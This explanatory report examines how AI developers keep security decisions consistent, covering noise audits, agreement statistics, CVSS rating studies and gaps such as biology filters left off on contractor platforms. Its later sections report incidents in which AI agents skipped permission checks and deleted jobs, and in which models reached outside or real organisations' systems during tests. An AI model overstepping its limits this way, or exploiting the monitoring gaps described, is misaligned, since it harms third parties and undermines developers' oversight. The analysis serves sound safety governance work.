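# Keeping security decisions consistent across teams and over time in AI organisations

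## What a consistent security decision is

Companies that develop large AI models have to protect the models from theft and misuse, and protect other people's systems from harm the models could do. Much of that work consists of recurring decisions, such as whether an engineer may open certain files, whether a test may go ahead, or whether an alarm is a reason to stop a job. These decisions are consistent when the company gives the same answer to cases that are alike in every way that affects the risk, regardless of who decides, which team receives the case, or when it arrives.

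Most research on inconsistent judgement comes from outside computing. Psychologists and lawyers have studied judges, doctors and insurance underwriters. Organisational researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with few serious accidents; the nuclear navy is a standard example. AI developers came to the subject later, mainly through written safety policies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. These policies set out who decides and on what grounds, but they leave much to judgement.

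### Five recurring decisions and who makes them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's protections, so access to the weights needs a separate decision. An engineer might ask for two days' access to an unreleased model's weights to trace a fault. Other engineers and security reviewers usually decide such requests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the company's controls on unreleased weights. Anthropic's policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) includes plans from October 2024 for temporary access with the fewest possible permissions, granted only after a stated justification and an employee's approval.

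Another decision is which safeguards each surface should have. A surface is a route by which people or programs reach a model, such as the public product, an internal tool, a contractor platform or a test environment. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Many safeguards are classifiers, which are models that read inputs, outputs or actions and flag or block prohibited ones. For example, a company must decide whether the filter that blocks weapons-related biology questions in its public chatbot should also run on the tool its own researchers use. The engineers who build safeguards make many of these choices themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff identify the ways a proposed deployment of the most capable models could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and set how effective each safeguard must be. An internal committee,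 the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient as a whole.

Researchers constantly need permission to run risky evaluations. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and some evaluations are hazardous by design. For example, OpenAI estimates what an attacker could extract from a model by testing a version that hardly ever refuses a request. Testers therefore use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Reviewers typically have to decide whether a test of hacking skill may run tonight, in a particular sandbox, with particular network rules. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Security reviewers now have more to approve, because every OpenAI research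 job that runs models as agents, acting through tools over many steps, must have an approved safety case (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, about the risk of an activity. It is less certain how much rigour this approval implies, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

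Engineers have less time to debate an alert. When a monitor flags an agent for trying to reach a blocked address, the on-call engineer has to decide whether to stop the job, wake a colleague or close the alert. OpenAI has a written plan for judging whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know, and it has response teams to investigate.

Approving a release means deciding whether a new model may go to the public. It is the rarest of the five decisions and is made at the most senior level. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the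 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to oversee the company. These arrangements change over time. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

The policies narrow these decisions but don't settle them. A threshold, for example, is a written level of capability or severity at which a stated measure becomes required, but two competent people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has reached it. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its own thresholds took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

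### Across people, across teams and over time

Inconsistency is easiest to see between people. If two reviewers on the same team receive the same request for access to weights, and one grants it while the other refuses, the engineer's access depends on who is on duty. Inconsistency between teams is harder to see. The group that runs the public product and the group that runs the research clusters may protect the same model against the same danger in different ways, and neither will notice because each sees only its own cases.

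Handing the decision to a committee does not fix this. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of the book *Noise* (2021), described an experiment with a music website on the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*. When visitors could see which songs were popular in their own group, early downloads strongly influenced later ones, and the same song could succeed in one group and fail in another. Likewise, a safety committee whose first two speakers favour a release may approve it when an equally qualified committee with a different speaking order would have rejected it. Olivier Sibony, another co-author of *Noise*, pointed out in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that when the boss gives her estimate first, the others gradually converge on it. One committee's unanimity is therefore poor evidence that a second committee would agree.

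Consistency over time means that a request refused in March is also refused in September, unless something relevant has changed. Such changes happen often, as models gain capabilities, attackers find new methods, and organisations revise their rules. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. A new answer is still consistent if the people who give it can point to the new fact or rule behind it, but not if the only change is that the old reviewer has left.

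### Bias, noise and correctness

A consistent answer can still be wrong. Sunstein's example is a scale that shows five pounds too much every morning. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine teams at a shooting arcade. One team's shots cluster round the bull's-eye. Another team is consistent but inaccurate, because its shots cluster well away from the bull's-eye, so regularly that a spectator could predict where the next will land. A team whose shots scatter all over the target is inconsistent.

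Bias, in this statistical sense, is the average error of a set of judgements that all lean the same way, and it need not involve prejudice. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Variation is only sometimes unwanted. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that it harms an organisation that has to speak with one voice, but that nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, and that a team of people with different expertise ought to notice different things. A security team should want its testers to attack a model in as many ways as they can think of, and its approvers to give the same answer on the same case.

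Total error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right risk score for a proposed test, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50, and three reviewers give it 60, 70 and 80. Their average is 70, so the bias is 20, and its square is 400. The scores differ from their average by −10, 0 and 10. The mean of the squares of these differences, called the variance, is 66.7. Noise is the square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, and is about 8.2. Bias squared plus noise squared is therefore 466.7. The mean squared error is the same, since the three errors are 10, 20 and 30, and the mean of their squares (100, 400 and 900) is 466.7. The two figures are always equal because each error is the reviewer's difference from the group average plus the bias, and the differences from the average add up to zero.

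The example also shows that agreement alone may reduce error only slightly, or even increase it. If the three reviewers confer and all settle on 70, the noise disappears but the mean squared error falls only to 400. If they all adopt the strictest score, 80, the error rises to 900, nearly double what it was when they disagreed. If they instead removed their bias but still disagreed, scoring 40, 50 and 60, the error would be 66.7. In other cases noise causes more error than bias, and Kahneman suspects that this is true in many situations.

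The equation is a limited guide to security because it treats a score 20 points too high and one 20 points too low as equally bad. Overrating a risk may delay work by a week, while underrating one may lead to a stolen model. Reviewers also have to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions. If every test scoring above 65 needs extra containment, the reviewer who gives this test a 60 would let it through without extra containment, and the other two would not. The same spread of scores around 20 wouldn't affect the decision. Opposite mistakes also don't cancel out in practice, because refusing a harmless request doesn't make up for approving a dangerous one.

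Bias is also harder to measure than noise. Kahneman noted that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving several people the same case and comparing their judgements. Measuring bias requires the correct answer or a good substitute, and for a new model's risks nobody may have either for months. A company can therefore see its reviewers agree more often without learning whether their decisions are right. Fixed rules and algorithms make this problem worse. Sibony observed that they remove noise altogether but may carry the biases of the people whose judgements went into them. If a classifier with a blind spot is installed on every surface, an attacker who finds the gap can exploit it everywhere.

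### The three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. Invented scores for two requests make the first two easy to tell apart.

| Reviewer | Contractor asks for model access | Test needs an internet connection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network specialist | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Stricter network specialist | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Insider-threat specialist | 60 | 40 | 50 |

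The two network specialists rank the requests in the same order, but one scores both requests 20 points higher. This is level noise, a difference in how severe people are on average. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of judges who differ in their sentences for bank robbery. The first network specialist and the insider-threat specialist have the same average score, so a manager who compared only averages would see no difference between them. But they disagree by 20 points on both requests, because one worries about connections and the other about people. This is pattern noise, a difference in how people weigh the features of a case.

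Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. A radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, and a responder who would have investigated an alert on Tuesday morning closes it at the end of a long Friday. The causes can be unrelated to the case. Sunstein's interviewer cited a review of about 200,000 immigration court decisions in which applicants were less likely to receive asylum on hot days.

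None of the three is visible in a single decision. Kahneman says that noise is statistical, and that it makes no sense to blame a particular error on it. An organisation handles enough access requests and alerts to compare decisions about them. But a company releases a major model only a few times a year, and no second committee decides the same release, so there is little to compare. Kahneman thinks methods that improve repeated judgements should also improve unique ones, which is plausible but hard to test on a release. People are also bad at guessing how noisy judgements are. Executives at one insurance company expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the figure was closer to 55 percent.

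### When different treatment is justified

Treating like cases alike leaves room to treat unlike cases differently. Three sorts of difference commonly justify it.

Models with different capabilities can warrant different security decisions, so giving a weaker model lighter protection is not inconsistent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes High capability, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which opens a new one. Models at both levels need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

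Exposure also matters. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls as access widens. Purpose can matter too. Anthropic's policy allows trusted users exemptions from classifiers. The reasoning in its 2024 plans is that staff vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and this vetting makes up for the missing safeguard. A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous account may therefore properly get different treatment for the same question.

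The requester's seniority, a close deadline, the wording of the form and the choice of reviewer can easily change a security decision, but none of them justifies a different one. A workable check is to ask the decision-maker which feature sets the case apart, and then whether that feature would change the answer for anyone else. "It's only internal" often passes the first part of this check but fails the second. An internal tool has fewer users than a public product, but it may also have fewer restrictions and a more capable model behind it, which is why Anthropic's recommendations for the industry single out internal tools. Several incidents in 2026 began in test environments that outsiders were never supposed to reach.

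Consistency is harder to judge when a decision depends on what competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms this, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A model's safeguards may therefore become lighter even though the model is as dangerous as before. The decision can still be consistent, because the condition is written down and would apply to any model. Whether it is correct depends on whether the extra risk is small, and reviewers can agree on that and still be wrong.

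## Measuring how much reviewers disagree

In a noise audit, several people judge the same cases independently so that an organisation can measure how much they disagree. Kahneman describes the best-known one, at a large insurance company, in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters priced invented but realistic cases of a kind they routinely handled, each about a financial firm that wanted insurance against fraud. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* dates the exercise to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48.

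Kahneman measured the disagreement between two underwriters by dividing the difference between their prices by the average. Prices of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000 and average $11,000, so the result is about 55 percent. That was also the median for the company's underwriters. Its executives had expected 10 percent, which is the gap between $9,500 and $10,500. The median for claims adjusters, who decide how much the company pays out, was 43 percent, according to strategy+business. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgements vary, the median answer was again 10 percent.

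In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman says he asked the executives how far apart they expected two randomly chosen underwriters to be. A precise guess is useful because, without one, managers can look at the results and decide they knew all along.

### Running an audit of security decisions

A security team can copy this design. The organiser writes a set of cases, ideally from past requests and alerts with the names removed. In one case, a contractor might ask for two weeks' access to an internal tool that runs an unreleased model without its biology filter. Each case should include every fact a reviewer would normally have, because reviewers will fill any gaps differently and the audit will then measure their guesses. The set needs both easy and hard cases. Reviewers will probably agree on most routine requests, so a set of only borderline ones would make the team look noisier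 than it is.

Reviewers tire, so each should get only a few cases at a time. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, studied how security staff rate software flaws. They tested ten cases on experienced raters, several of whom felt depleted afterwards, and cut the number to four for the main survey. Dividing cases among reviewers makes it possible to cover more. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, spread 25 cases over eight raters. All eight judged the same five, and each half of the group also judged a different ten.

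The reviewers then judge the cases alone, in different random orders, and hand in their answers before any discussion. Each gives a decision, a risk score and a one-sentence reason. They work alone because a team that confers produces a single answer, which has no spread to measure. This is unrealistic for many teams. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 55 percent of raters reported that colleagues always or often review their scores. To measure how noisy the final decisions are, an organiser can give the same cases to several committees and treat each committee as one reviewer.

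Some months later, the organiser mixes a few of the old cases with new ones and sends them to the same reviewers. This second round is the only way to measure occasion noise. Without it, the organiser can't tell a reviewer who was having a bad day from one with unusual views.

The organiser then computes the spread. For scores, a simple measure is the average gap between two reviewers. Scores of 60, 70 and 80 have gaps of 10, 10 and 20, which average 13.3. For yes-or-no decisions, the organiser can count how many pairs of reviewers agree. If six of eight reviewers approve a request and two refuse it, only 16 of the 28 possible pairs agree (15 pairs of approvers and one pair of refusers). Two of these reviewers chosen at random would therefore have a 57 percent chance of giving a requester the same answer.

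Finally, the reviewers meet to compare reasons. If they assumed different facts, the request form should ask for those facts. If they read a rule differently, somebody has to rewrite it, perhaps as a decision tree. If they agree on the facts and the rules but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a manager has to choose. The organiser should not use the results to rank the reviewers, because the one furthest from the average may be right.

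### Correcting agreement for chance

Two reviewers who both approve most requests will often agree even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 requests:

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A refuses | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 75 requests, so the observed agreement is 0.75. If they had decided at random but kept the same approval rates, both would have approved 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the requests and both would have refused 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Their chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

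kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. These reviewers agree on three-quarters of the requests, but that is only about three-eighths of the possible improvement over chance.

Raw agreement is most misleading when reviewers approve nearly everything, as they may do with routine access requests. Suppose A and B each approve 95 of 100 requests but refuse different ones. They agree on 90 requests but on none of the refusals, which are the decisions that protect the model. Agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly above the observed 0.90, so kappa is slightly negative, at −0.05.

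Kappa is also weak in such cases because it can depend on very few decisions. If both reviewers approve 97 requests, both refuse one, and each refuses one that the other approves, kappa is 0.49. If one reviewer had instead approved the request that both refused, kappa would fall to −0.01, although raw agreement would fall only from 98 to 97 percent. An organiser should therefore report the full table of both reviewers' decisions and include enough cases that deserve refusal.

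Weighted kappa suits ratings on an ordered scale because it gives partial credit when two people choose neighbouring levels, such as medium and high. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters or error.

### How consistently security staff rate software flaws

Much of the evidence on security judgements concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which companies use to decide how urgently to fix a software flaw. In version 3.1, a rater chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. A formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into a severity band, such as "high" for 7.0 to 8.9.

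Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, concentrating on three metrics that experienced raters had called troublesome. Users split about 70 to 30 on whether an attack on the Chrome browser through a malicious download counts as a network attack or a local one. For a flaw that lets an attacker plant code on a web page, 58 percent thought that an attack needs some action by the victim. According to CVSS's published examples, it does, because the victim has to open the page. The worst metric was Scope, which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond its own security boundary. Users split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws examined, so two users picked at random would agree only about 52 percent of the time. CVSS ratings as a whole may be more consistent, because the survey concentrated on troublesome metrics.

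Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the users rated four flaws, two of which they had rated before. When rating those two again, 68 percent of them changed the severity band of at least one. Each person had two chances to change, so the share of ratings that changed was lower, at 51 of 118, or 43 percent. For individual flaws, the share ranged from about 35 to 55 percent. The changes don't appear to come from a few careless raters, since 68 percent of people would also change at least one rating if every repeated rating had the same 43 percent chance of changing. The group did not become stricter or more lenient. Raters moved 27 ratings up and 24 down, which looks like occasion noise.

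Ordinary cases would probably produce fewer changes. The researchers chose two of the four repeated flaws because users disagreed about them in the main survey. The other two were missing precautions that some participants did not consider flaws. A small change in score can also move a rating into another band.

More experience did not always mean more accurate scores. Wunder and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Allodi and colleagues had security experts, information security students and computer science students score 30 flaws. The computer science students were the least accurate, and accuracy rose with years of work, but scores varied widely even within the groups with security knowledge. Among the 196 professional users, however, years of working with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. The two findings are compatible if basic training helps a beginner more than extra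 years help a professional. Users who consulted the official documents during an assessment tended to give better answers, but about 30 percent of users had never read them.

In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues looked for inconsistent scoring in the National Vulnerability Database, a public American catalogue of software flaws. They checked 2,234 groups of entries with identical descriptions and found different severity scores within 528 of them, or 24 percent. For example, three flaws in one HPE backup product share a one-sentence description but have scores from medium to critical. The 24 percent is not a precise measure of inconsistency, because entries with the same wording may describe different flaws, and the analysts may have known details that they left out. The researchers also counted any difference in score, however small. Still, a security team could search its old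 access requests in the same way, with little work for reviewers, and then look for the cause of each mismatch.

### Pooling independent judgements

Averaging several reviewers' judgements reduces noise but not bias. If the noise in individual risk scores is 12 points, the noise in the average of four reviewers is 6 points, and in the average of nine it is 4, because noise is divided by the square root of the number of reviewers. This works only if the reviewers' errors are independent, so they should write down their scores before they talk.

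Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, tested pooling security experts' judgements. In a pilot, six specialists from CESG, then the British government's technical authority on information security, studied an invented government system and together listed ten ways to attack it. Each then independently ranked the attacks by how hard they would be to carry out undetected. Their agreement on the rankings was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a set of random rankings. The specialists also rated the difficulty of each step and their confidence in that rating, which helps to separate real disagreement from missing information. In the main exercise, 39 experts assessed a system independently, and the researchers report that combining their opinions produced a coherent consensus.

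The individual rankings in the pilot also correlated well with the pooled ranking, with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each expert's ranking is part of the pool. One of the random rankings reached 0.75 in the same comparison.

Rankings also hide level noise, since strict and lenient reviewers can put items in the same order. This matters to a team that has to approve or refuse requests, but not to one that only has to decide which weakness to fix first.

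### Three tests on AI systems

Three studies from 2026 measured agreement among people who rated AI systems, with very different results. Aviv and colleagues found the most agreement, in a study of the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 threats after two practice examples. For every threat, they answered 21 narrow questions, 11 from a newer version of CVSS and 10 about the agent's contribution to the risk, such as how far it acts on its own. The researchers calculated a score from the answers and assigned it to a severity band, so the raters did not choose an overall severity themselves.

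Pairs of raters reached the same band 92 percent of the time. Two statistics that correct for chance agreement gave different results: Gwet's AC2 was 0.98, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. They differ partly because AC2 is less sensitive to ratings that bunch in a few bands, and the lower figure is safer to quote. The bands are also wide, so two raters could disagree on several of the 21 questions and still count as agreeing.

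Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, asked reviewers for a decision much closer to a release approval. They studied 75 agent skills for medical research. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill received two expert reviews, and each review gave a score out of 100 and one of four verdicts, from "Production Ready" to "Reject". The scores had an ICC of 0.30 and differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. The two reviews reached the same verdict on only 28 skills, or 37 percent. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the lack of a practice session before the ratings. The study design may also have added some noise, since two people shared the role of first expert and the experts recorded their ratings in different formats.

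In Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, three psychiatrists agreed poorly even after spending 90 minutes going over the rating scales and discussing examples. Each rated 360 AI-written answers to people with mental health problems on eight qualities, using scales from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by the ICC, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the researchers treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers to suicidal users than about answers concerning attention disorders.

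The lowest ICC was for whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had understood the task, and each applied a standard consistently.

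Pooling scores has limits when reviewers disagree in this way. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, and by the standard formula nine similar raters would raise it to about 0.77. But Jafari and colleagues object that this steadier average may match no clinician's actual judgement. An average of 3 for an answer without a reminder would reflect neither the view that a reminder is necessary nor the view that it isn't. They recommend training AI systems in ways that preserve such disagreements. A security team can record dissent, but somebody still has to choose the standard, because an engineer who asks for access needs a yes or a no.

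### Why some groups agree more than others

| Study | Practice beforehand | How raters reached a verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv and colleagues | Two examples | 21 narrow questions, then a formula | 92% same band; alpha 0.80 |
| Wunder and colleagues | None in the survey | Eight metrics, then a formula | About 60–40 split on Scope |
| Hou and colleagues | None | Overall score and verdict | 37% same verdict; ICC 0.30 |
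| Jafari and colleagues | 90-minute session | Eight broad ratings | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

Agreement seems to depend on whether the definitions settle the question before the rater sees the case. The payment raters had narrow questions and the same stated facts, including how the system was set up, and the version of CVSS they used no longer has the Scope metric. By contrast, the skill reviewers had to weigh very different qualities in a single verdict, and the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good answer must contain. Practice alone can't explain these results, because the psychiatrists had the longest session and agreed very little. A formula can't explain them either, because CVSS users had one and still disagreed.

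That explanation fits the four studies, but none of them tested it. They differ in subject, raters and statistics, and an alpha of 0.80 can't be compared directly with an ICC of 0.30. The ICC also falls when the cases are similar, because there is less real difference for the raters to detect. A better test would give the same security cases to two groups of reviewers, one with broad criteria and one with narrow ones.

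None of these studies covers a frontier AI developer's own security decisions, so they can't show how often two of its reviewers would disagree about access to weights or about an alert. If eight reviewers each judged ten cases in a first audit, the judging would take less than seven hours of staff time in total. This assumes five minutes per case, the median time that CVSS users report for an assessment.

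## When similar systems get different safeguards

A noise audit can only compare decisions, so it misses differences in protection that nobody decided on. Some of the widest differences at AI companies in 2026 were of this kind. The same model ran behind strong safeguards in one deployment and weak ones in another, and no reviewer had compared the two.

### How the gap opens

Companies tend to write safety rules for products, so the main review comes at launch, and a tool that never launches may never get one. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, so a model rated High can have less protection in a research cluster than in the public product without breaking the rule. The lighter protection makes sense if few people can use the research version and it can't reach outside systems, but someone has to check that both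 conditions hold.

New surfaces also appear faster than reviewers can check them. An engineer builds an internal tool in a week, a vendor starts collecting ratings, or a partner sets up a test environment, and each looks like a small addition. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company's staff were producing training environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them.

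A setting made for one purpose can spread to others. Engineers often give their own team more freedom by using a flag, a label that makes the software treat a request differently. If a colleague copies the code for another tool, the flag comes with it. Old instructions can have the same effect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents skipped permission checks and ran without monitoring. Staff found out when an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident.

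Finally, often nobody has a full list of surfaces. The product team knows the product, the vendor manager knows the contracts, and the researchers know their own clusters.

### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic's human feedback platforms had all these weaknesses. Contractors use the platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, and the company uses this feedback to improve the models. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 2026, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

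Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the lower of the two levels of chemical and biological threat it plans for. The vast majority of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the model, instead of being limited to rating a fixed set of answers. Most of them therefore had much the same access as a user of the public chatbot, but without the filter.

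The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations or passing them to reviewers. The raw transcripts still existed, but no alert prompted anyone to open them. Blocking and logging should have had separate switches. A trusted researcher may need an unblocked answer about a pathogen, but the question should still go to the review queue. An empty queue also doesn't show that nobody is asking dangerous questions, because the checks for them may be off.

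After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. None showed clear signs of misuse, though a handful touched on knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

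This is better evidence about the 62 transcripts than about the red-teaming ones. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like ordinary work. Staff found no clear misuse in their 30 transcripts, but if they drew those from the 378 flagged ones, up to about one in ten of the 378 could still have a problem, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The check also depends on how much Claude Sonnet 5 missed.

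Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi agrees that long interactions are more dangerous in general, but argues that a single interaction could still help an attacker substantially, because the attacker may be stuck on only a few points. Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar gaps it doesn't know about.

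The gap also undermined an earlier risk assessment. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and rated the risk as very low. In August it changed the February rating to low, explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The people who wrote the February report may have reasoned well about every surface they knew of, but a risk assessment can't be better than the list it starts from. (The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from very low to low. That change had a different cause, the evaluation incidents described below.)

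Anthropic had a second failure on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model directly, and had used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was accessible for about two weeks with no blocking biological classifiers in place. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks without Anthropic noticing.

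Independent reviewers have since examined other parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Neither section deals with biological weapons, and the finding of no clear misuse on the contractor platforms still rests on Anthropic's own check.

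### OpenAI's research environments

OpenAI's safeguards differed between research and production. In July 2026 it disclosed that several of its models had accessed Hugging Face's infrastructure during testing. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* explains that the models were running without the safeguards built into OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure their raw capabilities. OpenAI's own staff ran the test, so a rule that considered only who may use a model would have rated this environment as safe and missed the danger of what the models could do to other people's computers.

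The safety cases that OpenAI now requires for research jobs with agents bring its research environments closer to the standard for products. Researchers still don't need the same safeguards as the public product, but they have to explain what protects outsiders in their place. (How OpenAI handled its early alerts is a matter for the section on handovers.)

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the evaluations,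 had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026).

In a later account of its own mistakes, Anthropic said it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that was wrong, little else kept the model from reaching real systems. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it only had automated tools review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also admitted that its security work that spring had concentrated on its own systems and overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

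Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic eventually identified seven runs in which a model attacked real systems. It has not published its sampling rate, but if reviewers had read a random 5 percent of all runs, the chance of missing all seven would have been about 70 percent (0.95^7). Reading a sample afterwards also can't stop a run in progress. Each of the seven lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to alert someone.

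Once Anthropic searched all the runs it believed could have had internet access, it found the first three incidents within about a week, from evidence already in its transcripts. CyberScoop reported that two of the three affected organisations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

Even this search was incomplete. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling records for METR, and found in it an incident from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven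 months.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search, checking about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this check flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is stronger evidence than the July scan, though it can't rule out incidents that left no such signs or that Claude failed to recognise. A complete list of test environments and their network connections would have made the first search easier to define. Without one, Anthropic had to judge which transcripts might matter, and it left some out.

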